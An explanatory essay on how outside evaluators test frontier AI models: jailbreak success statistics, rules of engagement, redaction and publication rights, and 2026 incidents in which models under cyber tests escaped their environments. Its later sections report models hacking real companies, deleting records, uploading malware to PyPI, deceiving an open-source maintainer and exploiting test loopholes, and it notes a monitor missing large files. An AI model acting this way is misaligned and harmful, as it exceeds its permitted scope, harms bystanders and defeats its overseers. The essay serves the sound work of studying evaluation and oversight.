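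Testers may spend weeks reading descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide. According to the essay's summary, OpenAI's red-teaming paper recommends informed consent, fair pay and appropriate support. When NIST ran a pilot exercise with 51 red-teamers in 2024 and 2025, its office for protecting research participants reviewed the plan. For a commercial test, a sensible minimum would be to warn testers about the material before they accept the job and let them stop without losing pay for the work they have done.

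The agreement should also say whether the host may train on the test data. Training on successful attacks can help the host repair the model. But if it trains on the evaluator's questions, later versions may do well because they have memorized the answers, and the evaluator loses a test that took months to build. The agreement could let the host use successful attacks for repairs but forbid it to train on a reserved set of questions. OpenAI says it has given evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep their prompts and the model's answers, but its published excerpts contain no rule about training.

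AI agents, models that use tools and act without approval for each step, need to be told the limits of a test, just as human testers do. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents internet access for a cyber test but did not explicitly tell them how they could use it, and some went beyond the intended limits. After this and another incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, lowered safeguards, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions.

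### A flaw that appears in 3 of 200 attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one try and an answer on another. The host and the red team have to agree how often a failure must occur before it counts as a finding.

Suppose a developer called Tarn hires a red team to find out whether its new chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. The safeguards are on, and the settings match those planned for release. The red team sends the same jailbreak 200 times, each time in a new conversation. The chatbot refuses 197 times and gives usable instructions three times.

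The measured rate is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. Three successes aren't enough to fix the true rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Whether this is a finding depends on the criterion:

| Criterion agreed before the test | Result | Is it a finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Any usable answer counts | 3 usable answers | Yes |
| The measured rate must exceed 2% | 1.5% | No |
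| It counts unless the whole 95% interval lies below 2% | The interval reaches 4.3% | Yes |
| The new model must fail more often than the old one, which failed 8 times in 200 | 3 failures against 8 | No |
| An attacker with 100 attempts must have a better than even chance | About 78% | Yes |

The last figure is calculated from the chance that every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds 1.5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.985^*k*. That is 14% for 10 attempts and 78% for 100. An attacker would need about 67 attempts per success on average, so at two cents per attempt, usable instructions would cost about $1.34. OpenAI makes the same general point that a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

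For nerve agents, Tarn should choose the first criterion. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to have each one fixed and retested. Where no absolute limit is obvious, it suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a human. A comparison would suit a milder flaw, such as occasional rudeness to customers. But a drop from 8 failures to 3 is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally flawed models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

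The parties also need to agree on what counts as an attempt. If the red team had sent 20 different prompts ten times each, and all three successes had come from the same prompt, that prompt would have worked three times in ten, which the overall rate of 1.5% would not show. And if the red team had tried dozens of jailbreaks and reported only the best, luck would probably have inflated the figure. The red team should choose a jailbreak first and then measure its success rate in new attempts.

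Someone also has to decide which answers are usable. An automated grader that wrongly flagged 1% of refusals would produce about two false alarms in 200 attempts, so a chemist should read all three answers before Tarn and the red team argue about them. Scoring rules can change a result a great deal. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. That estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a loophole in the test.

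Without an agreed criterion, Tarn could choose the 2% threshold after seeing the results, and the red team could insist that any success counts. A clean result would also need careful interpretation, because a jailbreak that failed all 200 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.5%.

### What the international network recommends

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

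The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers to existing test questions. It explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, and mostly excludes tests of agents. Much of its advice would still help a red team, but it covers only some of the terms that AI rules of engagement need.

| Term | What the guidance says |
|---|---|
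| Model version | Record the version, the company running it and all relevant settings |
| Safeguards | Record whether they are on or off, justify the choice and document any jailbreak attempts |
| Number of attempts | Try each question several times, within the budget, and record how many |
| Success criterion | Choose a measure that fits the purpose, report the uncertainty and check automated graders against human judgement; no pass mark |
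| Dangerous content | No rule |
| Care for testers | No rule |
| Training on test data | Keeping questions private reduces the risk that a model has already seen them; no rule for developers |

The guidance advises evaluators to refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, which should usually hold 20–30% of the total. This guards against the same error as choosing a jailbreak and measuring its success on the same attempts. The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start working on the model. If Tarn and its red team did this together, neither could change the criterion later.

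But the guidance addresses evaluators and places no duties on developers. An evaluator can't record the exact version unless the developer discloses it, and may not notice if the developer substitutes a cheaper, weaker copy. The guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, which works only if comparable scores exist. UK AISI says the network will next agree on further best practices, with particular attention to agents. The network says it may take up red-teaming later, among other subjects.

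## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

In most tests so far, the developer has made the final decision on what an outside evaluator publishes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Evaluators see far more there, so what they may tell the public matters more. In October, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The agreements OpenAI signed in November are narrower.

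### Why the evaluator bargains from weakness

Developers mostly open their systems to evaluators by choice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published afterwards. Someone who reads a favourable report therefore can't tell whether the developer softened the findings or withheld worse ones. An evaluator can refuse the developer's terms, but then it gets no access to the system.

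Even without a threat from the host, an outside evaluator also has to consider whether developers will invite it again. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, have described a similar pressure on their August 2026 report about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

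An evaluator has little recourse if a developer punishes it for its findings. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the obstacles auditors face, according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University.

Payment can make the dependence worse. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI company that the consultancy Accenture bought in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an article in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture business from the partnership as well as the evaluation fee.

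METR says it takes no funding from the large AI developers, though it uses their models free of charge, according to the French technology site Clubic. Donors have made this easier by committing about $71 million in the six months to August (METR, 2026). Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement. No contract can remove ties of that kind. But METR could lose Anthropic's invitation and still pay its salaries, which protects it from the most direct kind of pressure.

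*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait a set period before moving between a developer and its auditor. It also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they examine. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls on frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the Forum is the developers' own body, so the fund would need managers whom the developers don't choose. Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for outside evaluations.

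### What a redaction right allows

A redaction right lets a developer remove specified information from an evaluator's report. It is weaker than a right of approval, which lets the developer stop publication.

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer from the nerve-agent test, invites an evaluator to check the software that watches its AI agents for misbehaviour. The evaluator plants 40 harmful actions and writes in its draft: "The monitor missed 12 of 40 actions, because it does not read very large files." Publishing this sentence would show the public how well the monitor works, but the reason for the misses would also show anyone who wants to evade the monitor how to do it. The contract determines how much of the sentence the evaluator may publish.

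| Tarn's right | What Tarn can do | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| To comment | Ask for corrections, which the evaluator may refuse | Whatever the evaluator decides to keep |
| To redact, while the evaluator may say so | Remove the explanation | The monitor missed 12 of 40; Tarn removed the reason, and the evaluator can say whether that matters |
| To redact, while the evaluator must keep quiet about it | Remove the explanation | The monitor missed 12 of 40, with no sign that anything is missing |
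| To approve publication | Block the whole sentence | Nothing |

METR's publication terms differed between two evaluations a few months apart. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, Tom's Guide reports.

How a contract defines confidential information matters as much as the kind of right it grants. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract treats everything the evaluator learns on site as confidential, the developer has something close to a veto, whatever the contract calls it. A short list of confidential categories, fixed before the work starts, therefore protects the evaluator better than a general promise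 to redact sparingly.

### How METR has judged redactions

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and removes some passages from the public versions. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to the missing text, so it can tell readers what sort of thing they aren't seeing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the redactions by four criteria, which METR had also used in a pilot review the year before:

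- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much of it.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reason Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any missing passage bears on a point where METR substantially disagrees with the report.

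The report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, though it noted that one of the passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

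These criteria apply only to passages that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the report. In one case, METR objected that Anthropic hadn't analysed why the model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. Similarly, in the pilot review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, but couldn't publish the answers.

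METR also used a shorter statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. Such a statement does the developers no harm and lets readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

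Redactions removed important evidence from METR's review, published on 5 November 2026, of Anthropic's account of how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, METR acknowledged that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Telling the public that part of the support was missing is much better than leaving an unexplained gap, but readers still cannot check that part of the argument.

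### The negotiations of October 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In mid-October, however, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working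 at another at the same time. A third person said such talks are difficult because the information a developer most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

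Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of their account. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over newcomers' reports. OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out control over parts of a report. Its description of standard practice also doesn't match a review it had hosted that summer, in which METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions on their own. One source said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

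On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's new terms the following day.

### The terms compared

The table lists the main arrangements of 2026, as described by Reuters, Clubic, thezvi and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how such work should be organised. A dash marks a term that these sources don't give.

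| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication | Redaction | Right to object publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI | One researcher from each; internal code, documents and some technical staff; an escort on site; OpenAI's devices, which stayed there | 21 July to 11 August | METR says it takes no money from large developers | A broad summary; OpenAI received all 61 pages | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | No right to disclose redactions independently |
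| METR and Redwood's incident investigation at OpenAI | Transcripts, with a fuller set only on the last visit; no queries to the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data | Six days over three visits; the first plan was two days | As above for METR | A public report, edited after OpenAI's feedback | OpenAI removed non-public information | They described the edits and whether these affected their conclusions |
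| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six staff with company hardware, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | As above for METR | METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Yes, without revealing the missing text |
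| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Details still open in September; more limited than METR's | — | Anthropic pays Accenture | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | — | — |
| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, signed 16 November | Selected models, data, systems and staff, depending on the assessment | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks | As above for METR; — for the others | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: no public results on internal-only models. Goodfire: findings as the work proceeds | Apollo: confidential information, even evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

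The incident investigation took three times as long as planned, partly because METR and Redwood noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts on the third visit, only after pointing out the gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but they could ask for the missing records only because they had noticed the gaps. A contract that limited the work to two days would have ended it before the fuller set arrived.

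METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous in the table. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that METR may publicly describe redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. In exchange, the six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it will generally try to share the architecture when there is good reason, after internal approval.

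Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company has defined three tiers:

1. In the first tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. In the second, they receive more information and publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
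3. In the third, where METR is alone so far, they add access close to an employee's.

Anthropic says newcomers start in the lower tier so that it can see whether they have the skills and can keep secrets. That is reasonable, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the first tier that hopes to reach the second has a reason not to offend the company. Anthropic can also refuse publication in this first tier. The approval right is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for a good evaluator, which include expertise, sufficient access, financial independence and freedom to publish. Faculty does not meet the last two at the start, because Anthropic pays it and may have to approve its reports.

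Each of OpenAI's four agreements covers a particular question. Apollo will send six people to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI notes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's.

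In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "deep access", including source code, training data and discussions with engineers. That is more than most earlier evaluators got. It still falls short of what Altman promised in September, as thezvi argues, because the evaluators can't read the staff's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of the four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so later ones may go further.

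### What staff may tell an evaluator

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from conversation. An engineer may mention that a monitoring tool was off for a week, or that a worrying test result never reached the people who approved a release. Apollo may not publish information it learns this way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from a remark that turns out to be wrong. But if Apollo can find no other evidence, OpenAI can also keep a true remark out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions.

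Such conversations also depend on what employees think will happen to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, including in work that involved an external evaluator.

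Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, gave a different account a week later. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him in person that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that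 he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising them, and that it remained committed to embedded evaluators. They did not describe the information or the breach.

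Outsiders can't settle this dispute. If the researchers passed on trade secrets, most employers would have dismissed them, and OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details. If they did only what their jobs required, the company punished them for helping an evaluator. Both sides agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of the reason for the dismissals. An employee who knows only that, and not what the three allegedly did wrong, has good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the case by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with evaluators. METR's proposal for private interviews addresses another part of the problem, because people speak more freely when their managers aren't present.

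### What terms should embedded evaluators have?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. They also want the work to be continuous, because a developer's models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with a further investigation after any serious incident. They count as embedded assessments both the METR and Redwood incident investigation and an earlier three-week exercise in March 2026, in which one METR employee tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. They consider both useful, but too short and too narrow to serve as a model.

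One proposal is for a detailed public report at least every quarter. It would cover the scope, the findings and the evidence for them, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet carried out. The developer would see the draft first and could redact sensitive information within narrow limits. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to this. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly matches it. The agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but it ends after four months and two reports.

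The proposal would also make a senior employee accountable for the developer's response and require the developer to publish a plan stating which recommendations it accepts. If a serious concern remained unresolved, it would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In time, concerns that those bodies failed to address would go to a government. This process resembles the repair plan in supervised tests of banks, except that complaints would first go to people inside the company.

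The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of outside evaluators, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. In September evaluators issued their conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. As Reuters and Tom's Guide describe it, the letter calls for:

- evaluators' independent control of their findings;
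- broad access to the developer;
- protection from retaliation;
- no other significant commercial business between an evaluator and the developer it assesses.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the last condition. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to put into practice. A contract can fix the fee in advance and stop a developer from cutting off access mid-term because it dislikes a report. But the developer can still decline to renew the contract, unless someone else chooses the evaluator.

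### How much secrecy is justified?

Developers limit testers' access and want some findings kept out of reports because the details could help attackers and competitors. The same evaluator may work with competing companies, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators can also expose information unintentionally. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic therefore offers to show evaluators a great deal in confidence if they publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions instead of the raw material. If developers couldn't trust evaluators to keep secrets, they would show them less, and published reports would have no redactions mainly because they contained little sensitive information.

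Evaluators answer that readers have to take a conclusion on trust if they cannot see the evidence, and outside evaluation was supposed to reduce the need for trust. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, advises evaluators to explain what they measured, how they measured it and why they chose that method, so that readers can judge the result. Readers cannot do so if a developer removes the method. The developers also have an interest in the outcome. Reuters notes that both companies are seeking valuations above a trillion dollars ahead of possible stock market listings, and whoever decides on the redactions could treat an embarrassing finding as a trade secret.

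This conflict is mostly about evidence rather than conclusions. An evaluator can report that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer has fixed it without publishing instructions for repeating it. Some of the measures that Charnock and colleagues suggest, such as supervising visitors, limiting what they take off site and imposing a waiting period before they work for a competitor, protect trade secrets without restricting what the report says. So there is a good case for narrow redactions, but a weak one for letting the developer approve conclusions or forbid any mention of redactions. Saying that a passage was removed rarely reveals its contents, and readers who don't know about the gap will trust the report too much.

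Withholding parts of a report from the public does less harm when someone with the power to act on it sees the full text. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Those examiners also keep many secrets, but they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR reports to nobody with that power and relies mainly on publication to press developers to act, so redactions reduce its influence more than they would a bank examiner's. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending full, unredacted reports to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, even when the public receives only a summary.

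Someone would also have to settle disputes over particular redactions. METR is now allowed to say publicly that Anthropic removed too much, but it can't show readers the passage, so they have to decide whom to believe. A regulator or another independent body could read the full text and rule on whether the passage fell within the agreed categories. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body to oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation for poor work, but withdrawing accreditation would not reverse a developer's redactions.

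## Who answers when an AI test harms someone outside it?

An evaluator can refuse to sign a developer's terms, but bystanders have no say in them. In 2026, AI models undergoing security tests broke into the systems of several organisations that had no part in the tests. The developers and their evaluator say they have warned the affected organisations and fixed the fault that let the models out of the test environment. They haven't said who would pay for any damage, and their contracts are private.

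### An invented company with a real domain

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv once called Pattern Labs, builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. One of its tests measures whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and checked whether anyone was using it. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they missed a little-known website domain with the same name.

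The models received the simulated target's made-up name and internal addresses. Their machines also had internet access, which Irregular says was unintentional. In most runs, the models attacked the simulated company. In a few, they went to the real domain, exploited its weaknesses, took login credentials and got into a live database.

Nobody noticed at the time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It looked through 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, which involved six runs:

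- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of software written in the Python language. The software was online for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
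- In one run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its simulated target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations the day it began the search and had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the break-in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the companies.

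The first search had missed some runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR's later investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The earliest known break-in therefore happened about half a year before the first search. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

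Irregular told OpenAI, another of its customers, on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had let its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploit a weakness at an unnamed company, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal systems.

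Google's model Gemini got into three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public repositories. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to announce the break-ins publicly because they had caused no harm. Google confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July.

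| Developer | When the break-ins happened | What the models reached | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, then from April | Several organisations, in four incidents | 30 July; later for the January incident |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | A real website and its data | 4 August |
| Meta | Not disclosed | One unnamed company | Early August |
| Google | May 2026 | Three unnamed companies | 18 September |

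The published figures cannot be combined into a single failure rate. Irregular says the incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations", which covers work for several customers. Anthropic's figure covers 141,006 of its own runs, chosen because it thought Claude could have got online in them. The January incident was outside that set. Both companies' figures also include only the break-ins that someone has found.

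Even rare failures matter because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. If each simulation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a break-in, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of causing at least one.

### Was the environment or the model at fault?

Whether an incident was an operational failure or a model failure affects who should be responsible, and Anthropic has partly changed its view on this. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told Claude in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise.

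After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards carrying on and their pursuit of the task as reckless. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

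Even the research model may have stopped only by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct in these tests.

Irregular, by contrast, argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real domain lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why some models carried on after finding evidence that the target was real, whereas Gemini, according to Google, stopped itself in all three of its cases.

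The environment was the more direct cause, because a closed network would have contained even a reckless model. But Anthropic hasn't tried to blame the whole failure on Irregular's network settings, and it can't, because it supplied the models, switched off the safeguards it ships with released versions and wrote the prompts.

### The UK institute's test

UK AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

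The most serious incident was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. An agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent deceptive messages to other people, some with harmful files. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

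One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Cleaning up after a run therefore protects bystanders as well as the test environment.

The prompt had no rule on internet use, but according to OpenAI, it did identify the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. In some runs, mistakes in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete without going beyond the permitted targets. However, agents sometimes went beyond them even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

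UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. Before publishing its account, the institute notified GitHub, where much of this had happened, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and tell the users the agents had contacted. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert.

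AISI also suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

### Hugging Face and the internal test

The attack on Hugging Face involved no outside red team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that it began in OpenAI's own evaluations, where models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied packages to the test machines. This let them get around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then took answers to the evaluation from Hugging Face's live database. According to ComplexDiscovery, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed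 it.

OpenAI built the models and the environment and ran the test itself, so it had no outside evaluator to share responsibility or question its precautions. A simple check that the test machines lacked direct internet access would have passed, because the models opened a route that hadn't been there.

It made no difference to Hugging Face whether OpenAI or a contractor ran the test. If duties to bystanders existed only in contracts between developers and evaluators, a developer running its own test would have no such duties.

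### Which cyber clause would have helped?

Rules of engagement for an ordinary penetration test would have covered much of what went wrong at Irregular, but some clauses would have helped far more than others.

| Clause | What happened in the Irregular tests | Likely effect of following the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every target | Engineers checked the invented name while designing the test and missed a real domain | Would have protected the company with that name, but not those reached through PyPI or the wide scan |
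| Get consent from outside owners | Nobody expected to touch outside systems, so nobody asked | None for owners whom nobody could have foreseen |
| Supervise the test live | The break-ins came to light weeks or months later | Would probably have shortened them |
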